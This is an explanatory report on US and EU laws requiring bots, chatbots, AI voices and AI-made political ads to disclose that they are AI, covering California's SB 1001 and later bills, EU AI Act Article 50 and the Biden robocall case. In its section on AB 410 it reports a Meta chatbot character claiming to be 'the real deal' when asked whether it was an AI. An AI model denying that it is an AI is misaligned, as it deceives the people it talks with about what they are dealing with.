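# Laws that require bots and AI persuaders to disclose that they are AI

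## What do bot disclosure laws require, and what became of California's first one?

Bot disclosure laws require people and companies that communicate through bots to disclose it. A bot is an online account or application whose messages are written by software rather than a person, though each law defines it differently. California enacted the first such law in the United States in 2018, when the bots that worried legislators were mostly fake accounts on Twitter and Facebook. Fluent chatbots have since raised the same issue in customer service, medicine and companionship, and other states, federal regulators and the European Union have written their own rules. Many of these rules are based on the assumption that people are harder to deceive or sway when they know they are talking to a machine.

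Identity disclosure tells someone that they are dealing with an AI and not a human, as when a shop's chat window opens with the words "I am an automated assistant". A content label is a visible notice that AI made or altered a text, image, recording or video. A 2024 California act, AB 3030, requires one on AI-written messages to patients unless a licensed or certified health care provider has read or reviewed them. Intent disclosure tells someone what an operator has instructed an AI to persuade them of, and how. A campaign's chatbot would do this if it began by telling a voter that the campaign had set it up to argue against a ballot measure, mainly on grounds of cost. None of the California bills discussed below requires intent disclosure. An older state rule on automatic dialling machines comes closest, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's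 *Bots* (2025). Under that rule, before a recording plays, a live person must state the nature of the call and the organisation behind it, ask whether the recipient agrees to listen, and warn them if the recording uses an artificial voice.

Lawmakers have wanted such notices for several reasons. One is to help people resist persuasion. People who realise that someone is trying to persuade them can discount the message (psychologists call this awareness persuasion knowledge), and a notice is supposed to put them on guard. Another is a right to know, whatever the bot is for. Assemblymember Wilson, who wrote a 2025 California bill on the subject, argued that Californians are entitled to know "who—or what" they are interacting with. A third is accountability, since a notice can help the recipient trace the message to its sender.

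A disclosure rule can serve one of these aims without serving the others. If experiments showed that people who know they are talking to an AI are swayed just as much, that would weaken the persuasion argument but not the argument that people have a right to know. And disclosing only "I am a bot" does nothing for accountability, because it doesn't identify the bot's owner. The dialling rule requires callers to name the organisation they represent, but California's bot law has no such requirement.

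### What SB 1001 forbids

Governor Jerry Brown signed SB 1001, a bill by State Senator Robert Hertzberg, on 28 September 2018, and it took effect on 1 July 2019. The enacted text, the California Legislature's *Bots* (2018), defines a bot as an automated online account for which "all or substantially all of the actions or posts" do not come from a person. An account that someone runs by hand is therefore not a bot, even if they schedule a few posts in advance. "Online" covers any public-facing website, web application or digital application, including social networks.

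California's first bot disclosure law allows people to use bots without disclosing them unless several conditions are met. The user must communicate with someone in California and intend to mislead that person about the bot's artificial identity. The user must also aim to knowingly deceive the person about the content of the communication, in order to bring about a purchase or sale or influence a vote in an election. If a company passed its bot off as a woman named Claire, a prosecutor would also have to prove that the company set out to deceive people about what "Claire" told them. The law does not cover a hidden bot that spreads rumours about a vaccine without trying to sell anything or influence an election.

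SB 1001 removes liability from a person who discloses that a bot is a bot, provided that the notice is clear, conspicuous and reasonably designed to inform the people the bot interacts with. The act therefore works more as a ban on one kind of fraud, with disclosure as a complete defence, than as a duty to disclose. The defence applies only to this act, because its duties add to those in other laws. A seller whose openly labelled bot makes false claims about a product can still be liable under California's false-advertising statute.

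The law's prohibition covers bots used "online", a word that carries no minimum number of visitors, so a deceptive sales bot is as unlawful on a hobby forum with 300 members as on Facebook. Summaries often say wrongly that the law applies only on platforms with at least 10 million monthly US visitors. That figure is part of the definition of "online platform", a term the act uses in only one operative clause, which exempts service providers such as web hosts from any duty. Even the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that had lobbied on the bill, made this mistake in its article welcoming the law. The confusion seems to come from earlier drafts, which appear in CalMatters' *SB 1001* (2018), a page in the California news organisation's database of bills. The June version defined a bot as an account "on an online platform" and set no visitor minimum for platforms. In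 August, legislators removed that phrase from the definition of a bot and, in the same amendment, added the 10 million figure to the definition of a platform.

### How the bill shrank

SB 1001 started in February 2018 as a minor amendment to the rules on retailers returning wine to suppliers. In March, Hertzberg replaced its contents with a proposal far more ambitious than the law that passed.

| | March 2018 draft | Final text |
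|---|---|---|
| What counts as a bot | Software that imitates a person so well that a reasonable person cannot tell | An automated account with all or nearly all of its activity not coming from a person |
| What is unlawful | Using a bot with the intention of misleading people, for any purpose, without clear disclosure | Misleading people about the bot's identity in order to deceive them about content, for the sake of a sale or a vote |
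| Duties of platforms | With 50 million or more monthly US visitors: take users' reports, investigate within 72 hours, decide whether to label or remove the bot, and send bimonthly reports to the Attorney General | None |
| Form of the notice | Larger or contrasting type; at least four seconds on screen in video; spoken at the start in audio | Clear, conspicuous and reasonably designed to inform |

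Hertzberg's case for the March draft appears in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Bots* (2018), an analysis for a hearing that April. He argued that people used bots to spread false news, drown out dissent and fake popularity, while social media companies did nothing to identify the bots. In support, the committee cited a New York Times investigation of Devumi, a company that had sold more than 200 million Twitter followers to over 200,000 customers, using about 3.5 million automated accounts. At least 55,000 of those accounts used the names, pictures or other details of real people. The committee also cited Oxford researchers who found that pro-Trump bots outnumbered pro-Clinton ones five to one just before the 2016 presidential election. It added that platforms had little reason to remove bots because investors judged them by their number of active users. Hertzberg wrote that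 bots, once properly identified, "can exist positively in the social media ecosystem".

EFF's first objection was that the draft was too broad. It argued that bots often carry the speech of real people, and that a rule for all bots would cover parody accounts and art projects as well as fraud. It also argued that a general labelling duty would lead to demands that account holders prove they are human, so anonymous speakers would lose their anonymity.

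EFF's most detailed complaint concerned the 72-hour investigations. Platforms guess whether an account is automated from signals such as its internet address, mouse movements and typing rhythm. Those signals can mislead when a person hides their location for privacy or dictates text because of a disability. With three days to decide and no penalty for error, a platform would find it easiest to take the account down. EFF expected organised trolls to report their opponents as bots, as they already abused copyright complaints and other reporting systems. A wrongly accused person might then have to show identification to get the account back.

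The June amendments removed the platforms' duties and limited the ban to deception intended to influence sales or votes. EFF called the result "a crucial victory", although CalMatters' record still lists EFF as an opponent of the bill on 30 August, along with the California Chamber of Commerce and the Internet Association. The Assembly passed the bill 64–14, and the Senate agreed to the changes 32–7.

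EFF was right to worry about false accusations, and the narrowing dealt with that. But it also left the law able to do much less about the problem Hertzberg described. Devumi sold followers and likes. An account that merely follows a celebrity communicates hardly any content it could deceive anyone about, and inflating an audience is not the same as selling something to the people fooled or influencing their votes. No one now has a duty to look for hidden bots either, although the platforms hold most of the data that would reveal them.

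### Penalties and enforcement

SB 1001 sets no penalty of its own. Perkins Coie's *I Am Robot* (2019), a law firm's note to clients, pointed to California's Unfair Competition Law, under which the Attorney General can seek court orders and up to $2,500 per violation. The firm also noted that SB 1001 gives private citizens no right to sue, but some may be able to sue under the Unfair Competition Law. According to the 2018 committee analysis, that law is open to district attorneys, some county and city lawyers, and anyone who has lost money or property through an unlawful business practice. This might include a customer whom a disguised bot talked into a worthless purchase, but it would not include a voter who was fooled without losing money or property.

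There is no evidence that anyone has used the law. In July 2025 the Senate Judiciary Committee reviewed SB 1001 before voting on a bill to strengthen it. Its analysis, which CalMatters' *AB 410* (2025) reproduces, names no case under the 2018 act. This doesn't prove that there were none, but the committee would probably have mentioned a successful prosecution. The statute also makes prosecution hard because someone has to discover the hidden bot, trace its owner and prove what the owner intended.

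### A chatbot that tells no lies

Suppose a customer asks about boots in the chat window of a shoe shop's website. Software replies under the name Sam, recommends a pair that is in stock, quotes the right price and completes the sale. The software never claims to be human, but the customer thinks Sam is a human clerk.

SB 1001 probably does not apply to this shop, because everything Sam told the customer was true. The human name might count as some evidence that the shop meant to mislead the customer into thinking Sam was a person, but the shop did not use that false impression to deceive anyone about the content of the conversation. Lawyers could also argue over whether a chat window is an "automated online account".

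AB 410, which Wilson introduced in February 2025, would have covered Sam. Its new duties would have applied whatever the person using the bot intended. It redefined a bot as an account or application that a reasonable person could believe is human and whose activity consists substantially of the output of generative AI, meaning AI that produces new text, images, video or audio modelled on its training data. Anyone who used such a bot to communicate autonomously would have had to ensure that it disclosed at first contact that it was a bot, answered truthfully if asked, and did not try to mislead people about its identity. Public prosecutors could have sought an injunction and $1,000 per violation. The bill would not have applied if Sam only picked from answers that the shop's staff had written in advance, because no generative AI would be involved.

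The duty to answer truthfully added to the opening notice, because a company could give that notice and still run a bot that later denied being an AI. The Senate analysis quotes tests by the magazine WIRED, which found that Meta's chatbot characters carried a line stating that AI generated their messages. Yet one of them, a chef called Max, replied "I'm the real deal, baby!" when the reporters asked whether it was an AI.

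EFF also objected to AB 410. In a letter to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, it argued that requiring disclosure from all bots, rather than just malicious or deceptive ones, served no significant interest and violated the First Amendment, because people write a chatbot's code and sometimes its words. The committee found both points debatable. It reasoned that the developers of a generative model do not choose its sentences, so its output is less closely tied to any human's speech, but conceded that some people shape a bot's output closely enough to claim it as their own. Wilson accepted amendments that limited the bill to bots that run without human oversight and could pass for human, which excluded cartoon characters in video games.

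Few others opposed the bill. Microsoft supported it, the campaign group Oakland Privacy withdrew its opposition, and the Assembly passed it by 77 votes to 2 in June 2025. The Senate Judiciary Committee then approved it 13 to 0. But the Senate Appropriations Committee, which weighs what bills will cost the state, blocked it on 29 August. The committee had warned in its analysis of "unknown, potentially significant" costs to the courts from new lawsuits, though whether cost was the real reason is unclear.

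### Customer service and companions

California has since extended the duty to one kind of chatbot at a time. AB 1609, by Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur, became law on 28 September 2026, and under California's usual timetable it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The final text, on the bill-tracking service GovBuddy's page *AB 1609* (2026), forbids large private businesses from representing a customer-service chatbot as human. If a reasonable person is likely to be misled, the business must also give a clear and conspicuous notice in the medium of the conversation. When customers ask for a human, it must make a good-faith effort to connect them to one within 15 minutes, or else offer an appointment within one business day. Penalties are up to $5,000 for an initial violation and $10,000 for each later one, and only public prosecutors can sue.

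Sam's employer would now have to disclose regardless of intent, but only if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million. Earlier drafts in CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026) had no such limit and applied to every operator of a customer-service chatbot available in the state. The aim has also shifted from preventing manipulation toward letting customers know when to ask for a person. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Customer service chatbots* (2026) focuses on wasted time and says little about manipulation. It cites a survey in which 81% of 594 consumers would rather wait a minute or more for a person than talk to an AI assistant immediately.

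Companion chatbots have drawn more legislation, with twelve states passing laws on them by September 2026, nine of which are due to take effect in 2027. California defines these chatbots as AI systems that give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over many conversations. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, found that all twelve laws require clear disclosure that the user is talking to an AI and a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. Some require the disclosure at the start, and others require it to be repeated. Washington State also requires providers to prevent their chatbots from expressly claiming to be human to any user, while several other states require this only for minors. California's SB 243 requires operators to remind users they know to be minors, at least every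 three hours, that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break.

New York was among the twelve because of an earlier statute, which had no special rules for children. On 28 October 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul signed a much stricter one, effective 1 January 2027. It prohibits a dozen "unsafe AI companion features" for users under 18 (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, Associated Press). According to the law firm Fox Rothschild, these include any output that suggests the AI is human, implies that it has a personal or professional relationship with the child, or flatters the child. Providers must check users' ages and offer at least one method that does not need government identification (LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*). The Attorney General can seek civil penalties of up to $25,000 (Xinhua, 2026, *New York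 signs law to protect children from AI chatbots*), and a developer could also have to shut the chatbot down and destroy data (Levy, 2026).

Disclosure is no defence under the New York law, whereas it is under SB 1001. A companion chatbot that tells a fourteen-year-old every morning that it is an AI still breaks the rules if it then flatters them. New York's legislators evidently doubted that a notice would protect a child who knows the companion is software and is attached to it anyway.

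### Keeping bots out of public meetings

A notice also helps little when the problem is the number of messages. State Senator Christopher Cabaldon, who represents several cities of fewer than 10,000 people, made that case in a hearing that CalMatters transcribed. He asked colleagues to imagine one of those cities receiving 20,000 or even 50,000 public comments two days before a meeting, too many for officials to process in time. Labeling every comment honestly would not reduce the number officials had to consider if the law entitled each sender to a hearing.

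His bill, SB 1159, removes the entitlement. California law lets a "person" request public records, speak at open meetings and comment on proposed regulations. According to the California Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a spring draft specified that "person" and similar terms in these laws do not include AI systems, autonomous agents, robots or other nonhuman entities. LegiScan's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) records that the final version passed the Assembly 74 to 0 and the Senate 37 to 0. The governor signed it on 30 September 2026.

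People may still use AI to take part. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the technology has helped individuals draft comments, and a comment drafted this way still comes from a person. A small city's clerk therefore faces much the same problem that EFF raised about platforms in 2018, which is how to tell a machine's message from a human's without making every resident prove who they are.

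## What does the EU AI Act require people to be told?

European Union law gives officials like that clerk some help. Since 2 August 2026, companies that offer new AI text generators in the EU have had to include a hidden, software-detectable mark in the output. This is one of several duties in Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Unlike California's SB 1001, Article 50 applies whether or not anyone intends to deceive. Its requirements help people recognise AI content, "reducing the risk of deception and manipulation", according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026).

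The official text, in the European Commission's *Article 50*, divides the duties between providers, which develop AI systems or put them on the market, and deployers, which use them in their own work.

| Duty | Who is bound | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Make chatbots and other interactive systems identify themselves as AI | Provider | Cases where this is obvious |
| Put a machine-readable mark in AI-made text, images, audio and video | Provider | Standard editing, and changes that do not substantially alter the user's material |
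| Inform people exposed to emotion recognition or biometric categorisation | Deployer | None beyond crime-fighting |
| Label deepfakes | Deployer | A lighter notice for evidently artistic, satirical or fictional works |
| Label AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest | Deployer | Text that a human has reviewed and for which someone holds editorial responsibility |

People must be given the information clearly, no later than when they first interact with the system or are first exposed to the content. Every duty has an exception for lawful crime-fighting, but people who use a chatbot to report crimes must still be told that it is AI.

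The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain the Act's vaguer terms. The Commission approved their content on 20 July but postponed formal adoption until the translations were finished, according to its *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026). The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

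### When a chatbot must identify itself

The first duty covers AI systems built for a two-way exchange with people. It does not cover out-of-office replies or tools that draft answers for a human to review and send. If the shoe shop's chatbot, Sam, ran on AI, its provider would have to build in a notice that it is AI, however small the shop.

A provider can omit the notice if the AI would be obvious to a "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" person, a standard from EU consumer law. Under the Commission's guidelines, the provider first identifies the system's likely users, including people outside its target market. It then considers what an average member of that group would realise, and must expect less if the group is likely to include children, elderly people or people with disabilities. The exception applies only if almost no doubt remains. A coding assistant available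 only to professional developers qualifies, but a help-desk chatbot on a public website does not. Public familiarity with chatbots makes no difference, because people who have heard of them may still not recognise one.

A lawyer quoted by the firm Pinsent Masons objected that this test, which appeared in the May draft of the guidelines, was too abstract for small companies without legal staff. The final version keeps the test, but a company that is unsure can display the notice anyway, which takes only a line of text.

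One prominent notice at the start is usually enough. A notice buried in the terms and conditions does not satisfy the duty, nor does a vague word such as "assistant". The Commission expects periodic reminders in riskier settings, including AI companions and chatbots that give financial or health advice. A chatbot must also disclose that it is an AI when someone asks, as California's failed AB 410 would have required. But the Commission wants providers to keep notices proportionate, because people stop noticing them when they see too many.

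AI agents, which carry out tasks such as making bookings or negotiating contracts, can contact people who never chose to use an AI. If a tenant's agent emails a landlord to ask for a lower rent, the guidelines require the agent to disclose that it is an AI and that it is acting for the tenant. Providers often cannot predict whom an agent will contact, so they must design it to identify itself wherever it is reasonably likely to interact with a person.

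Conventus Law, a legal news site, noted that the May draft went further than the Act, which never mentions agents. The Commission can reply that the Act covers an agent that emails a landlord, because the agent is plainly interacting with a person. The draft's requirement to name the tenant is harder to defend. A court could reject it because Article 50 requires only that people know they are interacting with an AI.

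### Hidden marks in AI output

A machine-readable mark lets people check a text or image after it has left the system that made it. It can be a watermark, which is a pattern in the content itself, or metadata, which is information stored with the file and is usually easier to remove. The provider must also make a detection tool available to people who may see the content. Marks and detectors must identify AI output accurately, withstand common alterations and deliberate attacks, and work with other companies' systems, as far as technically feasible.

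The Commission treats spellchecking and translation as standard editing, so their results need no mark, but an AI-written summary does. The marking requirement does not cover computer code or very short outputs, such as single words.

A mark could show the clerk with 20,000 public comments that AI wrote one of them, but not whether a resident sent it. A complaint about parking that a resident had a chatbot write would carry the same mark as the thousands of comments an operator generated.

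Systems on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to start marking their output, while newer ones had to do so immediately. The extension covered only marking, so older chatbots still had to identify themselves from August.

### Deepfakes, articles and emotion recognition

Deployers must label deepfakes in a way that people can see or hear without special tools. The Commission interprets "deepfake" broadly to include realistic people and events that do not exist but plausibly could, even if the deployer did not mean to deceive anyone. A realistic AI-made influencer who appears to test a product is therefore a deepfake, but a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower is not. A film that recreates a dead actor needs only a notice that does not spoil the viewing.

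Individuals have no labelling duty when they act in a purely personal capacity. Someone who makes a deepfake of a politician and posts it on social media for non-professional reasons can leave it unlabelled, and Article 50 does not require the platform to add a label. The EU's Digital Services Act partly fills this gap by requiring the largest platforms to reduce systemic risks. Prominently marking deceptive images, audio and video is one of the measures it lists that they may use.

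The rule on text applies to publications about subjects such as politics, public health or consumer safety. A newspaper can publish an AI-generated summary of a council decision without a label if an editor has checked its substance and someone holds legal responsibility for publishing it. The editor must check the facts, not just correct the grammar. The responsible person or organisation must be easy to identify. If an AI makes substantive changes after the editor signs off, the exception no longer applies.

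This exception serves accountability better than the right to know. Readers of the council story may never learn that an AI wrote it, but they can find out who is responsible for its mistakes. California made a similar choice in AB 3030, its law on AI-written messages to patients.

Emotion recognition systems infer people's feelings or intentions from biometric data such as their faces or voices. Biometric categorisation systems use such data to sort people into groups, for example by age. Article 50 requires a museum that estimates visitors' ages from their faces to tell them that the system is operating, which it could do with a notice at each entrance to the room. The museum does not have to say why it is using the system.

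While legislators were negotiating the Act, Access Now, European Digital Rights and other civil-society groups called for a ban on emotion recognition, arguing that transparency would not protect people from it. The Act bans it only in workplaces and schools, with narrow exceptions, and treats other uses as high-risk, which brings stricter requirements than a notice. But a sign about emotion recognition still leaves little choice to a shopper with only one supermarket nearby.

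### The Code of Practice and its label

Article 50 does not specify which watermark to use or what a label should look like. The voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, which six independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in June 2026, sets out practical measures for both. One section covers marking and detection by providers, and the other covers labelling by deployers.

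The code includes an optional EU icon in three versions, which PPC Land, a marketing news site, describes as a basic icon, one for fully AI-generated content and one for human-made content that AI has partly modified. CADE's *EU publishes icons for labelling AI-generated content* reports that people in the Commission's user tests recognised the basic icon better when it came with a text label such as "modified". In a separate experiment, researchers have tested whether a label makes people less persuaded by the content it is attached to.

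The European Commission counted 266 signatories on 18 November 2026, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The image generator Midjourney and Elon Musk's xAI are not on its list. Companies that do not sign have the same legal duties but must show in some other way that they meet them, and can expect more requests for information from regulators.

### Fines and enforcement

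A company that violates these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two.

National market surveillance authorities, the regulators that check whether products meet EU rules, do most of the enforcement. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, the Commission's AI Office handles systems whose provider also supplies the underlying general-purpose model, as well as AI built into the largest platforms and search engines. The AI Office would therefore oversee OpenAI's ChatGPT, while a national authority would oversee a small retailer's chatbot built on another company's model. Anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain.

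The Commission's guidance on Article 50 mentions no fines or formal cases. That is weak evidence that there are none, because the guidance might not cover investigations by national authorities. The duties are only four months old, and the extension for older systems ended this week.

### A campaign's chatbot

Suppose a political party in an EU country wants voters to support a cut in fuel tax. The party licenses a chatbot from a software company and instructs it to argue that the cut would help commuters and to avoid discussing the effect on public services. The chatbot contacts voters through a messaging app and answers their replies.

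The software company must ensure that the chatbot identifies itself as an AI in its first message. The company cannot rely on the "obvious" exception, because the chatbot contacts the general public. The party is only a deployer, so this duty does not bind it. If the party had commissioned the chatbot and run it under its own name, the party would be a provider too.

Article 50 does not require a political party that uses a chatbot to persuade voters to disclose who is paying for the messages or what it told the chatbot to argue. If the chatbot counts as an agent, the guidelines would require it to name the party, but not the party's donors. The hidden mark in AI-generated text would not provide this information either, because the Commission wants providers to leave out information about the text's creator. The rule on public-interest text does not apply to a private conversation, which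 is not a publication, but it would apply if the chatbot posted its arguments publicly and nobody at the party reviewed them. The party could avoid the AI notice by having volunteers properly review and send every reply, because voters would then be dealing with a person.

Regulation (EU) 2024/900, which has applied in full since 10 October 2025, fills part of the gap. It covers advertising by or for parties and other political actors, and advertising by others that aims to influence a vote or legislation. Each ad must name its sponsor and show where to find a notice about its funding. If a campaign uses personal data to select its audience, voters must also be able to see the main targeting parameters. Online, it may use such data only if the voter supplied it and explicitly consented to its use for political advertising.

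| What a voter might want to know | Article 50 | Regulation 2024/900 |
|---|---|---|
| Is this an AI? | Yes, from the first message | Only whether AI helped to target or deliver the ad |
| Who is behind it? | Only under the non-binding guidance on agents | Yes, including whoever ultimately controls the sponsor |
| How much did it cost, and where did the money come from? | No | Yes, as total amounts and general sources |
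| Why did it contact me? | No | Yes, if the campaign used personal data for targeting |
| What did the campaign tell it to argue? | No | No |

The advertising regulation does not clearly cover every political use of chatbots. It requires an ad's publisher to label the ad, and it defines a publisher as a provider of advertising services. A messaging firm hired by a political party would qualify, but it is less clear whether a party that sends the messages itself would, even though the regulation counts in-house activities as political advertising. The targeting rules focus on how a campaign selects its audience, so they may not cover a chatbot that changes its argument after a voter mentions mid-conversation that they drive to work.

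Google and Meta stopped carrying political ads in the EU in autumn 2025 rather than comply with the advertising regulation, and Meta called its requirements unworkable. The rules require a lot of record-keeping, but without records voters could not trace an ad to the people who paid for it.

Neither law requires people to be told the intent behind a message. A voter could learn that the messages come from an AI, that the party paid for them and that it selected people by age and district. They would still not know that the party had told the chatbot to avoid discussing public services.

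## What have US regulators and states done about AI voices in calls and AI in political ads?

The United States has no federal equivalent of Article 50 or of the EU's regulation on political advertising. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates phone calls and broadcasting, and the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces campaign finance law, both considered rules on AI in 2024, but neither currently requires campaigns to disclose that they use AI. Many states require disclaimers on some AI-made political ads, but federal judges have ruled against such laws in California and Montana.

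### The New Hampshire robocalls

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of likely Democratic voters received a robocall (a call that is automatically dialled or uses an artificial or prerecorded voice). A voice that sounded like President Biden's told them to "save your vote for the November election", although people who vote in the primary can also vote in November.

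Steve Kramer, a political consultant, wrote the script. According to the FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024), he paid a street magician $150 to produce the recording with ElevenLabs software. A calling firm then placed 9,581 calls, which displayed the number of a former state Democratic Party chair who was urging voters to write in Biden's name. Kramer was working for Dean Phillips, who was running against Biden, but Phillips did not know about the calls, according to Perkins Coie (2024). Kramer later told a jury that he had meant the calls as a warning about AI.

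The FCC fined Kramer $6 million in September 2024 for the false caller ID, not for the AI voice. The Truth in Caller ID Act forbids callers to display misleading numbers to defraud or cause harm, regardless of what is said on the call. A human impressionist who read the same script from the same false number could therefore have faced the same fine. The FCC did note that a cloned voice may be further evidence of harmful intent.

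Lingo Telecom, which put the calls on the phone network, agreed to pay $1 million. The FCC had first sought $2 million (WBUR, 2024). New Hampshire prosecutors charged Kramer with 11 counts of voter suppression and 11 of impersonating a candidate, but a jury acquitted him of all 22 in June 2025 (New Hampshire Public Radio, *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty*, 2025).

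The League of Women Voters and three voters had more success with a civil suit. In May 2025 a court approved a settlement with two companies that helped send the calls, according to Free Speech For People's *Court-Approved Settlement Resolves League of Women Voters' Robocall Lawsuit* (2025). A judge later found that Kramer had violated the Voting Rights Act, the Telephone Consumer Protection Act and two state laws on political messages, as the League of Women Voters reported. He ordered Kramer to pay each voter $7,500 and banned him from repeating the conduct nationwide. The plaintiffs won by default, as the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire (2025) records, so nobody argued Kramer's side. That makes the ruling a weak precedent, although a League official called it a "critical precedent" in Insurance Journal (2025). By December 2025 Kramer had refused to pay the FCC's fine,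 and he planned to defy the civil order too.

A duty to disclose the AI voice probably would not have stopped Kramer, who was already disguising the call's origin with someone else's phone number. But it might have made him easier to punish, because prosecutors would have had to prove only that the voice was artificial and that the call did not disclose it. Kramer could not have disputed either fact.

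### Consent to AI voices

On 8 February 2024, less than three weeks after the calls, the FCC ruled unanimously that AI-generated voices are "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991. The act restricts calls that use an artificial or prerecorded voice, and callers generally need the recipient's prior consent to make such calls to a mobile phone. The ruling confirmed that these restrictions apply to cloned voices and to software that holds a conversation.

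This rule requires callers to get consent, not to disclose that a voice is AI-generated. Suppose a state senator clones her own voice and uses it to call supporters who have agreed to receive recorded messages from her campaign. The call must identify who is responsible for it, as any recorded call must, but it does not have to mention that the voice is AI-generated. Supporters may well believe she recorded the message herself.

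Ahead of the 2026 midterm elections, the Club for Growth, a conservative group, asked the FCC in August to let political callers use artificial voices, including AI ones, in calls to mobile phones without the recipient's consent. Its president argued that the FCC already exempts calls about package deliveries, bank accounts and doctor's appointments, and that political speech deserves at least as much protection, according to ABC News' *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (2026). The group also said that AI voices would let campaigns reach voters in more languages. Anna Gomez, the FCC's only Democratic commissioner, predicted "a tsunami of robocalls and misinformation".

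The comparison with package deliveries is reasonable in part, since it is odd for a shipping company to have more freedom to call than a candidate. But a campaign is more likely than a delivery company to have a reason to imitate someone's voice. The petition would have removed the consent requirement, which is voters' main protection against such calls, without requiring an AI notice in its place. An FCC spokesperson told Reuters that the agency had "zero plans" to act on the request, according to Token Runner's *Robocalls Before the Midterms* (2026).

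### The FCC's proposals for disclosure

In August 2024 the FCC proposed requiring callers to disclose their use of AI as well as get consent. The notice (Federal Register, 2024) defines an AI-generated call as one that uses "computational technology or other machine learning" to produce a voice or text for an outbound call. This definition is broad enough to include fairly simple text-to-speech software, but it excludes AI systems that answer the phone, so a bank could still use one to take customers' calls without telling them.

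When asking for consent to artificial-voice calls, callers would have had to make clear that these might include AI calls. Automated texts with AI-written content would have needed a similar notice. The state senator would also have had to disclose the AI voice at the start of each call. The FCC asked whether a special tone or an on-screen icon could serve as this disclosure. It also asked whether people should be able to refuse AI calls while still accepting other recordings from the same caller.

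The proposal's main difficulty was that banks and other large callers rely on existing consent agreements that never mention AI and would be expensive to replace. The FCC considered letting callers keep using these agreements, in which case many people would receive notice only at the start of the call. It also proposed exempting people with speech or hearing disabilities who make calls using an artificial voice, because the consent rules could otherwise expose them to lawsuits.

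The FCC's other proposal, from July 2024, covered political ads on broadcast radio and television, cable and satellite. It would have required stations to ask advertisers whether an ad contained AI-generated content and, if it did, to say so on air and in their public files. The FCC's Democratic majority advanced the plan by three votes to two. Jessica Rosenworcel, then the agency's chair, argued that voters had a right to know when a campaign used AI.

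Brendan Carr, one of the two Republicans who voted against it, replied that the FCC lacked the authority and was interfering too close to an election. He also argued that the rule would confuse people, because an ad would carry a notice on television but not on a streaming service, where the FCC had no power to require one. This is a serious problem, because viewers used to seeing notices on television might take an unlabelled ad on a streaming service for real footage. But Congress could fix this by extending the rule to streaming, so the objection is no reason to think disclosure itself is a bad idea.

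Carr has chaired the FCC since January 2025, and there is no sign that it has adopted either proposal. In the September 2026 article *What State AI Election Laws Mean For The 2026 Midterms*, Shapanka, a lawyer at the firm Covington, described an "absence of federal rules" on AI in elections.

### The FEC and the president's order

In September 2024 the FEC also declined to write AI rules, rejecting a petition from the consumer group Public Citizen. It said an existing ban on fraudulent misrepresentation applies whatever technology a campaign uses. The ban bars candidates and their agents from pretending to speak for an opponent in a damaging way, but it does not require anyone to disclose the use of AI. A candidate who released a fake recording as an opponent's own message could violate it, but an attack ad that names its real sponsor and shows the opponent in a fabricated scene might not.

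In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order meant to limit state AI laws. It told the Commerce Department to identify objectionable ones, including those that force companies to make disclosures in violation of the First Amendment. Within 90 days of that evaluation, the FCC was to start considering a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). FedScoop reported that FCC Chairman Brendan Carr told Congress the agency would open the proceeding and was "open-minded on where that goes".

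An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and the FCC can override one only if Congress has given it the power. Attorneys general from 23 jurisdictions argued that Congress has not. They said the FCC may stop states from obstructing telecommunications networks, but that state laws on matters such as AI scams and rent-setting do not obstruct them (Duane Morris' *23 State Attorneys General Urge FCC to Stand Down*). A year after the order, there is no sign of a federal disclosure standard, so the state laws remain in force unless a court blocks them.

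The same order led the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, to propose a policy closer to intent disclosure. Under the draft, open for comment until 31 July 2026, the FTC would pursue AI companies that steer their systems' answers toward "undisclosed objectives, including ideological agendas", according to Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption* (2026). The FTC could bring a case against a company that secretly tuned its chatbot to favour one party, though the company could presumably avoid this by telling users. The policy would probably not apply to a political campaign that gave a chatbot its own instructions, because the FTC regulates commerce.

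### What state disclaimer laws require

Twenty states had rules on disclosing AI in political ads by October 2024, according to Engadget's *Viewers don't trust candidates who use generative AI in political ads*. Montana added its own in 2025. Shapanka saw no consensus among the state laws. One California law, AB 2355, requires political committees to disclose when AI generated or substantially altered an ad, while Montana requires a disclaimer only on deepfakes.

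The Montana Legislature's *An Act Regulating the Use of Deepfakes in Election Communications* (2025) applies when all of these conditions are met:

- The ad shows a candidate or party in a way that a reasonable person would take for real, or that fundamentally changes the impression left by an original recording.
- Its makers intend to injure the reputation of that candidate or party, or otherwise to deceive a voter.
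- Whoever pays for it knows, or should know, that it is a deepfake.
- It appears within 60 days of the start of voting.

Such an ad is illegal unless it carries a disclaimer that AI has "significantly edited" it and that it shows speech or conduct that "falsely appears to be authentic or truthful". In print, the disclaimer must be in bold type of at least 12 points. In a video, it must stay on screen throughout and fill at least 4% of the picture's height. In audio, it must last at least eight seconds. Satire and parody are exempt, as are broadcasters that are paid to run the ad.
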